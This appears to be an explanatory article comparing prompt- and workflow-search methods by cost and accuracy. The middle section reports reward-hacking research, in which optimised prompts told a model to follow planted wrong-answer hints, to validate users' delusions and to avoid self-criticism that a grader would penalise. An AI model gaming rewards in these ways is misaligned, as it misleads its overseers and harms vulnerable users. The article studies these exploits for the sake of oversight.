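Here p is the model's current probability for a response, p₀ is its probability before this stage of training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the safe step and halving that of the unsafe one lowers the loss to 0.626. Each pair therefore changes the model's behaviour at the step where it went wrong, whereas training on final answers alone doesn't identify which step was at fault.

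These are the averages for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful rate and the helpfulness score come from three sets of harmful requests, and accuracy comes from three sets of ordinary questions:

| Agent | Harmful answers (%) | Helpfulness | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.1 | 2.21 | 28.4 |
| Search-R1, trained only for accuracy | 57.8 | 2.15 | 34.1 |
| Safesearch, trained for both | 20.0 | **2.52** | 33.1 |
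| COMPASS | **18.0** | 2.49 | **35.3** |

Training only for accuracy made the agent more capable and more harmful. Both safety methods, COMPASS and Safesearch, avoided most of this trade-off. COMPASS used 10,000 training questions, while Safesearch used 91,000. That smaller training set is more impressive than COMPASS's two-point lead in safety. Its lead in accuracy comes almost entirely from one test of 125 questions, on which it answered nine more correctly than Safesearch.

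COMPASS lowered the harmful rate of an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B from 27.3% to 14.6% and raised its accuracy from 30.1% to 34.1%. Shen and colleagues generated the training examples with Qwen, so the traces found by search were useful for more than one model.

Part of the improvement may come from the agent searching less. On one set of harmful requests, the Qwen agent took 5.0 steps on average before training and 2.6 afterwards. Harmful answers were more common when the agent searched, even when each query looked safe.

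### Can people read what a search has learned?

A reviewer can read a searched prompt, delete any bad instructions and keep the rest. Nobody can read the lessons in it once training has put them into the weights. A developer can restore an old set of weights, but this removes the bad habit and everything else the model learned in that training run. Singla and colleagues read their optimised prompts and found no serious problems.

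However, a prompt search raises whatever score it is given, even one from a flawed grader. *PrefPO*, a 2026 paper on prompt optimisation, reports that its own method gamed the evaluation criteria at a rate of 37%, compared with 86% for TextGrad, an earlier method. Prompts can also become tedious to review. The same paper found that existing methods could produce prompts 14.7 times their original length, or prompts with 34% repetitive content.

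The oversight argument therefore depends on whether a prompt that exploits a grader does so openly. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested this with GEPA, which improves a pool of prompts by having a model reflect on their results. GEPA doesn't use MCTS, but it rewrites prompts in much the same way as PromptAgent, so the results probably carry over.

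They built three tasks with flawed rewards:

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the reward favoured agreement if the user's history showed blind trust in AI, and sensible answers if the user was sceptical.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to criticise its own solution. The grader read this criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

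They optimised prompts for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and separately trained the same model with reinforcement learning on the same rewards. A language model then checked whether the optimised prompts and the trained model's reasoning traces openly stated the exploit.

The prompts often openly told the model to exploit the hint. In one version of the multiple-choice test, a black square marked the hinted answer. The best prompt told the model to choose that answer and added, "This rule overrides all facts, logic, and Question text." Across the six kinds of hint, the best prompts scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the flawed reward but only 0.38 to 0.40 when scored on correct answers.

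*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph's post on an earlier version, includes a prompt for the conversations about delusions. The prompt divides users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer", and tells the model to debunk the sceptic's suspicion and validate the believer's. After editing, only the advice to cite scientific evidence and suggest help such as therapy remained.

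For models that often exploited the reward, prompts revealed the exploit more consistently than reasoning traces did on all three tasks. The difference was largest in the word puzzle, where the exploit was stated in about 1% of the trained model's traces and 93% of the prompts from searches told to look for exploits.

That last condition matters because three of the four versions of GEPA in the study explicitly asked the optimiser to find exploits, and an optimiser following that request would naturally write them down. Without the request, the multiple-choice results were almost the same, but the search found the exploits in the other two tasks much less often. Only one ordinary run on each of those two tasks produced prompts that exploited the reward more than 60% of the time. In the word puzzle, the prompts from that run stated the exploit in 32% of cases. The evidence that an ordinary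 prompt search reveals its exploits is therefore strong for the multiple-choice task but weak for the other two.

The comparison also depends on the judge. Biddulph and Carroll rechecked 500 prompts and 500 traces with a different model, and its verdicts differed from the first judge's on about 4% of the prompts and 18% of the traces. For the delusion task, among the models that used the exploit most, the second judge's verdicts would raise the share of traces that reveal it from 45% to about 75%. Traces often describe doing something suspicious without giving the reason, whereas a prompt has to contain an instruction that works.

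Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, which puts traces at a disadvantage. For complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, they expect prompts to be about as revealing as traces.

Deleting the bad instructions reduced the exploitation and improved performance on the real goal, but sometimes left traces of the exploit. One edited prompt kept an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and this made it copy the script's answer more often. A careful reader might find these lines odd without realising what they do. The editing model in these experiments was given the exploit to remove, but a reviewer of a real system may not know which exploit to look for.

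A prompt may also not reveal a problem the model had before the search. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so nothing in the search favoured adding an instruction against self-criticism. The model's existing habits need separate tests, because reading the prompt only shows what the search added.

Even a readable prompt may not show how the search arrived at it. Liu, Xia and colleagues argue in *Reflection in the Dark* that GEPA's path to a prompt is hard to interpret because GEPA doesn't label the reasons for its changes. Starting from a defective prompt, GEPA lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 23.81% to 13.50%. A tree that stores each prompt with its parent, its score and the feedback behind it would give a reviewer more information about how the search reached that prompt, although the feedback is a model's guess about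 what went wrong.

Readability may also limit performance. In two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as well as reinforcement learning. Those scores came from flawed rewards, so the shortfall did no harm, but the same limit could apply to skills that developers do want. Biddulph and Carroll suggest combining the two methods, and using prompt search to find flaws in a reward before training a model on it.

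## What does it cost compared with other ways of finding prompts?

The cost of a prompt search comes from running the base model to score prompts and calling the optimiser to write them. With or without a tree, the total is

cost = prompts × examples per prompt × cost of one run + cost of the optimiser's calls

and the cost of one run is

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

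Providers charge several times more for output tokens than for input tokens, because a model processes its input all at once but generates its output one token at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose the company with the customer complaints tests 100 prompts on 150 examples each, which takes 15,000 runs of the base model. If each run has 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the search uses 7.5 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens. Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, give prices in dollars per million tokens for five models, averaged over the providers that sell them. At those prices, the 15,000 runs cost:

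| Base model | Input price | Output price | 15,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 0.08 | 0.32 | $1.08 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.11 | 0.41 | $1.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.12 | 0.49 | $1.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.72 | 25.43 | $59 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 21.00 | 168.00 | $410 |

The optimiser's share of the bill depends on which model writes the prompts. Suppose the optimiser makes two calls per prompt, as PromptAgent does, each with 3,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimiser, the 200 calls cost about $4.70. That is almost three times the cost of scoring the prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, but about a twelfth of the cost of scoring them with Claude Opus 4.6. In *CAPO*, Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) used the same model for optimising and scoring, and found that scoring took 97% of the input tokens.

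If GPT-OSS-120B writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the 15,000 scoring runs cost about $16 instead of $1.64.

The company can save money by dropping weak prompts early. If it scores all 100 prompts on 30 examples and only the best 30 prompts on the other 120, it needs 6,600 runs, 56% fewer than scoring every prompt on all 150 examples. This saves about $33 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the base model. With GPT-OSS-120B it saves 92 cents, which is less than the optimiser costs.

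A good prompt can do badly on the first 30 examples and be eliminated. Suppose one prompt has a true accuracy of 0.76 and the rest have 0.70. If the errors in their scores are independent, the better prompt has about a 42% chance of being eliminated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because all the prompts are scored on the same examples, that chance falls to about 12%.

### How the rival methods work

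Most alternatives to PromptAgent also write prompts, score them and build on the good ones. They differ in what information the optimiser receives and how they choose among the resulting prompts. The last method in this table comes from *GEPA* (2025), and Biddulph and Carroll used it in their reward-hacking experiments.

| Method | How it proposes prompts | How it selects them |
|---|---|---|
| APE | A model infers instructions from sample inputs and answers, then paraphrases the best | Highest scores |
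| OPRO | The optimiser reads earlier prompts with their scores and tries to write a better one | High scorers stay in the list it reads |
| ProTeGi (also called APO) | The optimiser criticises the prompt's errors and edits it | Beam search |
| EvoPrompt | A model merges existing prompts and varies the result | The best prompts survive each generation |
| PromptBreeder | Like EvoPrompt, but the instructions for varying prompts also evolve | The better prompts survive |
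| TextGrad | Written criticism passes back through a system's steps, and a model revises each prompt | One line of revisions |
| MIPROv2 | A model writes instructions, and the program collects worked examples to go with them | A statistical model of past scores picks combinations to test |
| GEPA | A model reflects on full records of runs, including reasoning and tool calls | Keeps prompts that no other prompt beats across the board |

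EvoPrompt doesn't give its optimiser information about why a prompt failed, so the method relies on testing many variants. With its original settings, it uses 4 to 6 million input tokens and 2 to 3 million output tokens per task. Zehle and colleagues estimate that one search costs about $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Claude Opus 4. At Claude Opus 4.6 prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $90.

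### PromptAgent's cost in dollars

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of PromptAgent and four competing methods on the same five tasks. It also introduces SPO, a much cheaper method that needs no answer key.

SPO starts with a simple prompt and three questions. In each round, the optimiser reads the best prompt so far and the answers it produced, and writes a new prompt. The base model answers the same three questions with the new prompt, and a judge compares the new answers with the old ones. If the new answers win, the new prompt replaces the old one. Each round takes eight model calls, so a ten-round search takes only about 80.

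GPT-4o-mini was the base model throughout. The scores are averages over the five tasks, which include difficult science questions, competition mathematics and judging whether political statements are true:

| Method | Average score | Search cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.6 | none |
| Chain of thought | 63.8 | none |
| Step-back prompt | 65.0 | none |
| TextGrad | 63.9 | $13.14 |
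| APE | 64.8 | $9.07 |
| PromptBreeder | 64.5 | $4.82 |
| OPRO | 66.6 | $4.51 |
| PromptAgent | 65.0 | $2.71 |
| SPO | **66.9** | **$0.15** |

SPO cost between 1.1% and 5.6% as much as the other searches, of which PromptAgent was the cheapest. SPO saves money mainly by using only three questions, while other methods use many more. Accuracy on three questions would be almost useless as a score because it can take only four values. A judge that reads the full answers gets more information from each question, although it may favour answers that look better but aren't.

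Even the expensive searches gained little on these tasks. The step-back prompt, a fixed prompt that tells the model to first consider the general principle behind a question, matched PromptAgent's average score without any search. PromptAgent scored highest of any method on one task, working out what a pronoun refers to. It scored lowest on competition mathematics, with 41.4 compared with the 42.1 GPT-4o-mini scored when given only the question.

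### PromptAgent's cost in prompts

PromptAgent did much better when Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared methods in *No Loss, No Gain*. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the base model and DeepSeek-R1 as the optimiser, and counted the prompts each method generated.

Their own method, GRACE, writes one prompt at a time. It gives the optimiser three examples the current prompt got right and three it got wrong, which makes the optimiser less likely to fix an error by breaking something that works. GRACE rejects the new prompt unless it scores higher on the validation examples. After five rejections in a row, the optimiser shortens the prompt and replaces overly specific advice with general advice, and the search continues from there.

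These are averages over 11 tasks, most of which are also in the original PromptAgent paper:

| Method | Prompts generated | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | none | 75.0 |
| EvoPrompt | about 300 | 81.7 |
| OPRO | about 300 | 84.1 |
| ProTeGi | about 300 | 86.3 |
| PromptAgent | about 300 | 86.9 |
| GRACE | up to 80 | **91.4** |

Comparing 80 prompts with 300 exaggerates GRACE's saving. On the one task whose progress Shi and colleagues plot in detail, the rival methods levelled off after a few updates, and those that learn from errors made most of their gains in the first two or three steps. Someone using PromptAgent could therefore have stopped much earlier and lost little.

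Selection bias also probably makes all the scores somewhat too high, because Shi and colleagues ran the prompts with the highest validation scores on the test set and reported the best result. They did this for every method, so it may not favour GRACE. Some of GRACE's lead also comes from small tests. It scored 85 to PromptAgent's 75 on judging the similarity of biomedical sentences, which would be a difference of four answers if the test used the same 40 items as Wang and colleagues.

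### Dropping weak prompts early

CAPO, the method that Zehle and colleagues introduced, builds on EvoPrompt and tries to spend fewer runs on bad prompts. In each round, a model merges randomly chosen pairs of prompts and varies the results. The old and new prompts then compete in a race:

1. The program runs every prompt on the same block of examples.
2. It compares the prompts in pairs with a statistical test. If the population has room for ten prompts, it drops a prompt once more than ten others are significantly better.
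3. It runs the remaining prompts on another block, and continues until only ten are left or it reaches a limit on the number of blocks.
4. If more than ten remain at the limit, it keeps the ten with the highest average scores.

The test is lenient, with a 20% risk of a false positive when there is no real difference. But the program drops a prompt only after it loses many such comparisons, so it is unlikely to drop the best one.

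Racing saved 44% of the evaluations on average but did not improve the final result. With a budget of 5 million input tokens, CAPO scored 73.7% on grade-school mathematics with racing and 75.0% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Its main benefit was finding good prompts earlier, which helps a user who stops the search early.

With that budget, CAPO scored highest in 11 of 15 combinations of model and task. Much of its advantage came from adding worked examples to the prompt. On the same mathematics problems, CAPO's accuracy fell to 59.2% without the examples, and EvoPrompt scored 50.9%.

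Worked examples make prompts longer, and the company pays for the extra tokens every time it uses the prompt. On sorting news stories by topic, CAPO's prompts averaged 481 tokens and EvoPrompt's averaged 28, but their accuracies were almost the same, at 88.8% and 88.7%. Over 100,000 stories, the longer prompt adds about 45 million input tokens, which cost about $5 with GPT-OSS-120B and about $123 with Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the searches in this section cost less than $123.

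CAPO subtracts a penalty for prompt length, and the user has to set the size of that penalty before the search. MO-CAPO returns several prompts with different trade-offs between cost and accuracy, and the user chooses among them afterwards. It measures cost with the single-run formula above, so even a short prompt counts as expensive if it makes the model write long answers.

To save evaluations, MO-CAPO first tests a new prompt on one block of examples and compares it with whichever of its current best prompts is closest in accuracy and cost. If the existing prompt is at least as good on both measures and better on one, MO-CAPO stops testing the new prompt but can still use it as a parent for later ones. Büssing and colleagues compared MO-CAPO with a standard evolutionary method that tests every prompt in full. MO-CAPO scored better in 8 of 12 cases on a measure of how well the selected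 prompts do on new data, and it often reached competitive results with much less computation.

### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Another way to use fewer runs is to learn more from each one. A score shows only whether an answer was right, while GEPA's optimiser reads the full record of each run, including reasoning and tool output. *GEPA* reports that even a few rollouts (runs of the system on one example) often produced a large improvement. It also reports that GEPA outperformed MIPROv2 by over 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics contest.

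The paper also compares GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and changes the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, but GEPA improved much faster and finished with a substantially higher score.

A prompt search doesn't necessarily need fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning. The company's search would take 15,000, not far below GRPO's 24,000. Rollout counts also leave out some of each method's computation, since GRPO has to compute gradients on hardware that can hold the model, while GEPA has to generate the optimiser's reflections. In performance, GEPA fell short of reinforcement learning on two of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, and Büssing and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which CAPO outperformed it.

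An optimiser can also do more analysis between tests. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that searches for prompts and programs and uses more than 70% of its tool calls to reason with Python. This analysis usually costs less than running candidates.

### The price of an AFlow search

Workflows usually cost more to test than prompts. In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used AFlow with GPT-4o-mini to search for a workflow that plans the analysis of satellite images, and one search cost about $44. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, report a search on competition mathematics that cost $22.50 and took 184 minutes. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), scoring the workflows in one search cost about $2.56, not counting the optimiser.

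The number of test runs probably explains most of this range. The $2.56 search tested 20 workflows on 20 puzzles each, for a total of 400 runs at 0.64 cents each. Li, Wang and colleagues gave AFlow 248 example tasks, 20 rounds and five validation runs per round. If every workflow ran five times on all 248 tasks, the search made 24,800 runs at less than 0.2 cents each.

The $44 search improved the overall structure of the plans more than their choice of tools. On 996 new tasks, the workflow it found scored 0.68 for structural similarity to the reference plans, compared with 0.55 for a chain-of-thought prompt. Its F1 score for including the essential tools was 0.44, compared with 0.42 for the prompt. An agent that Li, Wang and colleagues designed by hand, following the usual order of work in the field, also scored 0.68 for structure but reached 0.63 for tools.

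### Why the figures are hard to compare

Counting prompts ignores how many examples each prompt ran on and how long the texts were. Counting calls has a similar problem, as a comparison in *MoPrO-SD* (Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues, 2026) shows. The task was to decide whether a social media post supports, opposes or is neutral towards something, such as a policy or a public figure. The paper's own method splits the prompt into six parts and rewrites one part at a time. UniPrompt, another method in the comparison, also works on a structured prompt.

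The table gives the cost of one search, including a final test, with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The dollar amounts are calculated from the prices given by Büssing and colleagues, and the scores are F1 averaged over the three labels.

| Method | Calls | Tokens (millions) | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 36,035 | 17.2 | $1.42 | 56.6 |
| MoPrO-SD | 12,568 | 19.5 | $1.84 | 71.1 |
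| CAPO | 48,224 | 30.2 | $2.50 | 60.3 |
| UniPrompt, shared starting prompt | 30,211 | 24.8 | $2.78 | 71.4 |
| EvoPrompt, genetic version | 53,437 | 31.6 | $3.21 | 62.3 |
| UniPrompt, its own starting prompt | 36,944 | 24.3 | $3.98 | 71.1 |
| EvoPrompt, differential version | 40,972 | 47.2 | $5.58 | 65.4 |

MoPrO-SD made about a third as many calls as OPRO but used more tokens. The two UniPrompt searches used almost the same number of tokens, but one cost 43% more because many more of its tokens were output. A chain-of-thought prompt, which needed no search, scored 67.1, higher than OPRO, CAPO and both versions of EvoPrompt.

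Methods also tend to do best in their inventors' own papers. Zehle and colleagues, who developed CAPO, found that it beat the genetic version of EvoPrompt in 12 of 15 cases. In tests by Sabbaghan and colleagues, it did so in 10 of 20. The different tasks may explain the gap, but researchers also know how to set up their own method well and have less reason to spend time tuning a rival's.

PromptWizard has a model criticise and rewrite both the instructions and the worked examples. Zehle and colleagues note that it reportedly outperformed earlier methods with far fewer calls. In their own tests, it used about 25,000 input tokens per search, while the other methods had a budget of 5 million. But with all three base models, its prompts had a lower average accuracy than the unoptimised ones. With Llama 3.3, it sorted news stories into four topics with 23.3% accuracy, about what guessing would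 achieve. A score that low suggests that something went wrong, such as answers in a format the scorer didn't accept, so it is weak evidence of how well PromptWizard normally works.

### Spreading the cost

A company pays for a search once, so the cost per use falls as it uses the result more:

cost per use = search cost / number of uses + cost of one run

Du and colleagues report that AFlow's search on competition mathematics cost $22.50, and running the finished workflow on the whole test set cost $1.66. The workflow would have to run on nearly 14 times as many problems to cost as much as the search, so a test set is too small to show whether a search is worth its price.

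A search can pay for itself quickly if it lets a cheaper model do the work. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 with PromptAgent's prompts scored higher on average than GPT-4 with human-written ones. With the token counts from the worked example, processing 100,000 complaints costs about $390 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $11 with GPT-OSS-120B. A search costing about $6 that made the cheaper model accurate enough would pay for itself after roughly 1,700 complaints.

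Zhang and colleagues reused AFlow's workflows on other models, while Du and colleagues reused its past searches on new tasks. In their system, SWIFT, a model derives general rules from good and bad workflows in earlier AFlow searches, including rules for how each step should format its output. For a new task, the model reads these rules and some successful workflows from other tasks, then writes a complete workflow in one attempt, which costs about $0.004. SWIFT averaged 85.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 82.3% for AFlow, although the AFlow scores came from an earlier paper rather than a new run.

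Du and colleagues put the total cost of the earlier searches at about $112.50, or five times the cost of the mathematics search. Counting that cost, SWIFT becomes cheaper than searching separately after about five new tasks. A company that has already paid for the earlier searches saves money from the first task.

Reuse works best when the new task resembles the old ones. SWIFT's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 55.1% to 47.7% when its example workflows came from the wrong field, below the 51.3% for AFlow's search. A reused workflow can also be too complicated for the model that runs it. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 58.2% on the same kind of problems when it answered directly, but 48.4% with SWIFT's workflow.

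## On an equal budget, does the tree beat simpler prompt search?

PromptAgent beat APE on all 12 of its original test tasks, but its optimiser uses the base model's errors and APE's doesn't, so the result can't show whether the tree helped. To isolate the tree's effect, a researcher has to keep the method of writing new prompts the same, give every search the same budget, and change only the rule for choosing which prompt to revise next. They also have to run each search several times, because the optimiser's rewrites are partly random.

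PromptAgent, HarnessFlow and AgentUCT all report tests of roughly this kind. Only AgentUCT repeated the searches, and its results are the least favourable to standard tree search.

### PromptAgent against simpler searches

Wang and colleagues replaced PromptAgent's MCTS with three simpler searches, keeping its error feedback and its method of rewriting prompts. Each simpler search wrote 72 new prompts:

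- One-step sampling rewrote the starting prompt 72 times and kept the best result. The paper calls this "Monte Carlo search", although it builds no tree beyond the first level.
- Greedy search wrote nine rewrites, moved to the best one, and repeated this for eight levels.
- Beam search also wrote nine prompts per level for eight levels, but it kept the best three at each level and rewrote each of them three times.

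These were the scores with GPT-3.5 in 2023:

| Task | Test questions | One-step | Greedy | Beam | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a table of penguins | 79 | 0.772 | 0.810 | 0.823 | **0.873** |
| Similarity of biomedical sentences | 40 | 0.575 | 0.700 | 0.675 | **0.750** |
| Naming a shape | 200 | 0.490 | 0.545 | 0.610 | **0.670** |
| Judging causes | 100 | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.610 | **0.670** |
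| Subjective or objective sentences | 1,000 | 0.692 | 0.778 | 0.765 | **0.806** |
| Average | | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.697 | **0.754** |

Human-written prompts averaged 0.472 on these five tasks. One round of rewriting added about 16 points, building on earlier rewrites added another six, and replacing greedy search with MCTS added 5.6. Tree search therefore accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement.

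MCTS scored highest on every task, but it beat the next-best search by only four questions on the penguin task, two on the biomedical sentences and one on judging causes. Its leads of 12 questions on naming shapes and 28 on classifying sentences are better evidence that the tree outperforms simpler search.

MCTS also had another advantage. Its scores in this comparison are the same as in the paper's main results, for which Wang and colleagues tried three tree sizes on each task and kept the one with the best rewards. The simpler searches had one size each. Choosing the best of three searches helps even if all three sizes are equally good on average. Suppose the quality of the final prompt varies between searches with a standard deviation of five points, and the rewards correctly identify the best prompt. The best of three would then be about four points above average, which would explain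 most of the 5.6-point lead.

A standard deviation of five points is a guess, because Wang and colleagues didn't report repeated searches. If it were two points, choosing the best of three would add only about 1.7 points.

### What a count of prompts leaves out

Wang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of prompts each search explored. The plot includes greedy search with 34 and 72 prompts, and APE with 150. Most of PromptAgent's results combine high accuracy with relatively few prompts. Neither the larger greedy search nor APE matched PromptAgent's accuracy.

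The number of prompts in one tree doesn't include the prompts in the trees of other sizes that Wang and colleagues ran and discarded. It also doesn't account for prompt length. PromptAgent's prompts are usually longer than APE's, so they take more tokens to write and test.

The plot also doesn't show how long each search takes. One-step sampling can test all 72 prompts at once, while greedy search has to wait for scores eight times and PromptAgent even more often.

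### HarnessFlow's test of its selection rule

HarnessFlow draws the next harness to edit from the five with the highest scores, favouring both high scores and few children. Hong and colleagues repeated the search with each preference alone, keeping the same coding agent, library and limit of 15 attempts. These are the scores on held-out tasks, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Score alone | Few children alone | Mixture |
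|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench | 74.19 | 72.80 | **81.83** |
| AppWorld | 78.76 | 79.81 | **80.76** |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.83 | 68.33 | **75.40** |
| Average | 73.93 | 73.65 | **79.33** |

All three versions kept the tree and could return to earlier harnesses, so this experiment compares ways of using a tree and doesn't test whether having one helps. Meta-Harness, which keeps no tree, averaged 73.4 on the same three benchmarks with the same number of attempts. HarnessFlow with only one of its two preferences therefore did hardly better than a search without a tree, even though it also had its library of modules.

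The mixture beats score alone by 5.4 points, and the reported standard deviations are all below three points. Those deviations come from running each finished harness five times, so they don't measure how much results vary between searches. Hong and colleagues report only one search for each rule on each benchmark.

On SWE-bench Verified, the initial harness scored 67.1, and both single-preference searches ended less than two points above it. The mixture's best harness came from a chain of four edits. If the coding agent hadn't proposed the first one or two, that search might have ended with a score similar to the others.

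Hong and colleagues ran two more searches with the mixture, which provide a rough check on the main comparison. One had no library, and the other started from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. On TAU2-bench they scored 77.6 and 76.0, 3.5 and 1.8 points above the search using score alone, while the main search led it by 7.6 points. On AppWorld the two additional searches scored 80.6 and 79.6, while the searches with a single preference scored 78.8 and 79.8. The mixture probably helps, but by less than the main comparison suggests.

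### AgentUCT: adding a penalty for cost

*Agent-UCT* describes a more careful experiment, in which each search looks for a good workflow for answering HotpotQA questions from supplied documents. A workflow uses one option for each stage, such as rewriting the question, retrieving passages and ranking them. All the searches choose from the same 61,344 possible workflows.

The paper's method, AgentUCT, subtracts a cost penalty from the usual UCT score:

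score = Q + c × √(ln(N + 1) / n) − (β / C) × b

Here b is the predicted cost of the next complete test in that branch, C is a reference cost, and β determines how much cost matters. The system saves the result of every stage, so a workflow that begins with the same stages as an earlier one can reuse those results and costs less to test. The backup passes only the quality score up the tree, so a low cost doesn't raise a branch's Q.

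Costs are measured in weighted tokens, the number of tokens times the model's size in billions of parameters. β was set to 2 and C to about 1.47 million. In one recorded choice, AgentUCT picked an option that scored 0.035 lower on the first two terms but was predicted to save 0.76 million weighted tokens. That saving added 1.03 to the option's relative score, and Q only ranges from 0 to 1, so cost can easily outweigh quality at these settings.

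Each search had a budget of 32 million weighted tokens and tested every workflow it chose on 150 training questions. The system then compared up to five of the best workflows on 300 validation questions and measured the winner's F1 on 300 test questions. The researchers ran 11 selection methods with the same five random seeds, which allowed them to compare the methods seed by seed:

| Method | How it chooses the next workflow | Mean F1 (%) | Standard deviation |
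|---|---|---|---|
| AgentUCT | UCT with the cost penalty | **69.57** | 0.28 |
| Random branches | Same tree, but picks branches at random | 68.80 | 0.87 |
| AgentUCT-NextC | Penalty covers only the next unpaid stage | 68.22 | 1.96 |
| UCT | No cost penalty | 68.01 | 1.12 |
| MSBO | Statistical model decides whether to start a workflow or finish one | 67.44 | 2.53 |
| AgentUCT-StaticFull | Cost estimates never change | 67.36 | 2.67 |
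| FLASH* | Tests a varied sample, then uses statistical models | 67.29 | 0.85 |
| EEIPU | Statistical models of quality and cost | 67.29 | 0.78 |
| AFlow | A language model edits one of the best four workflows | 67.25 | 1.57 |
| Random workflows | Draws complete workflows at random, with no tree | 67.18 | 1.59 |
| LaMBO | Favours workflows that keep the same early stages | 66.11 | 2.62 |

AgentUCT beat ordinary UCT on all five seeds, by an average of 1.56 points, though the margin on one seed was only 0.07. Ordinary UCT did slightly worse than picking branches at random in the same tree, so its selection rule had no visible benefit.

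UCT beat random workflows with all five seeds, by 0.8 points on average. But every tree search, including the one that selected branches at random, first tested one workflow for each of the eight ways to handle the question. This varied start probably explains the gain better than UCT's formula does.

Most of the improvement came from drawing workflows at random and keeping the best one. Fifty random workflows averaged 60.6% on the test questions. Drawing about 17 and keeping the one that did best on training and validation questions raised the score to 67.2%, and AgentUCT added another 2.4 points.

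The tree had little chance to help because the budget allowed only about 18 complete tests per search. The first eight alone used 12 to 17 million weighted tokens. After those eight, the four original tree searches made 214 recorded choices between branches, all at the root. Below that level, the program filled in the remaining stages at random. The search was therefore much closer to a bandit problem with eight options than to the deep tree search used in Go.

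The cost penalty didn't lead AgentUCT to complete more tests. It averaged 17.6 and UCT averaged 17.8, so AgentUCT must have done better by testing different workflows. If the cheaper options happened to suit these questions, the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. The researchers had also seen the test questions during development, which makes a small lead less convincing.

A second experiment searched over workflows written as Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. Each search tested roughly 50 to 160 workflows, and some made choices four levels down the tree. With the largest budget, AgentUCT and AFlow both averaged 93.07% and UCT averaged 92.67%, a difference of about one question out of 300. With the smallest budget, AgentUCT led AFlow by 1.5 points, but nearly all of that lead came from one of the five seeds.

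*Agent-UCT* also proves that the search's total loss from testing workflows worse than the best one grows at most logarithmically with the number of tests. The proof applies to a finite set of workflows with fixed scores and relies on the search eventually testing all of them. A search that tests 18 of 61,344 workflows does not come close to testing them all.

### ReAPO: revising a single line of prompts

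In *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues at UiPath, a software company that sells AI agents, asked whether prompt search needs a tree or a population of candidates. In their system, ReAPO, one agent repeatedly revises a single prompt.

The agent first runs the starting prompt on every training example. It reads the records of up to 15 of the worst results, compares them with the correct answers or expected behaviour, and looks for recurring kinds of mistake. It then edits the prompt and tests the new version on the whole training set. If the score falls, the agent normally goes back to the best version so far. After five or six revisions, ReAPO returns the prompt with the highest training score.

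Dumitrescu and colleagues compared ReAPO with GEPA, which keeps a pool of prompts, on six public benchmarks. GPT-4.1 Mini both wrote the prompts and did the tasks. The two methods scored similarly on five benchmarks. GEPA did better on the sixth, PUPA, scoring 93.0 to ReAPO's 91.4. In PUPA, the system has to use an outside model without revealing the user's private information.

ReAPO used 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts than GEPA, depending on the benchmark. All six searches together cost $17.4 with ReAPO and $64.5 with GEPA. When GPT-5 wrote the prompts, ReAPO had a clear lead on three benchmarks, including PUPA, and GEPA had none.

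GEPA is an evolutionary method, so these results are only indirect evidence about MCTS. ReAPO and GEPA also worked from different information, since ReAPO could read full records of each run while GEPA received feedback written for each task. And GEPA used a fixed number of rollouts, so it may have found prompts nearly as good as its final ones long before it stopped. The comparison shows that revising a single prompt repeatedly can be enough, but it doesn't show that GEPA's pool of prompts was useless.

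The information ReAPO received after each revision mattered a great deal. With GPT-4.1 Mini writing the prompts, ReAPO scored 68.5 on HotpotQA. When Dumitrescu and colleagues gave it only the overall score after each revision, it scored 39.3, the same as the starting prompt. Under the same restriction, GPT-5 lost only 1.4 points on HotpotQA, perhaps because it could already write a good prompt for such questions, but it lost 35 points on the less familiar task of scheduling meetings. No change of search method discussed here made nearly that much difference.

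### An early mistake that ReAPO couldn't undo

Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested both methods on five business tasks, with GPT-5 in both roles and roughly equal numbers of rollouts. These are the scores on four of them:

| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim History | 57.3 | **90.3** | 80.2 |
| Meeting scheduling | 44.0 | 70.0 | **85.9** |
| Product questions | 83.7 | 73.3 | **92.6** |
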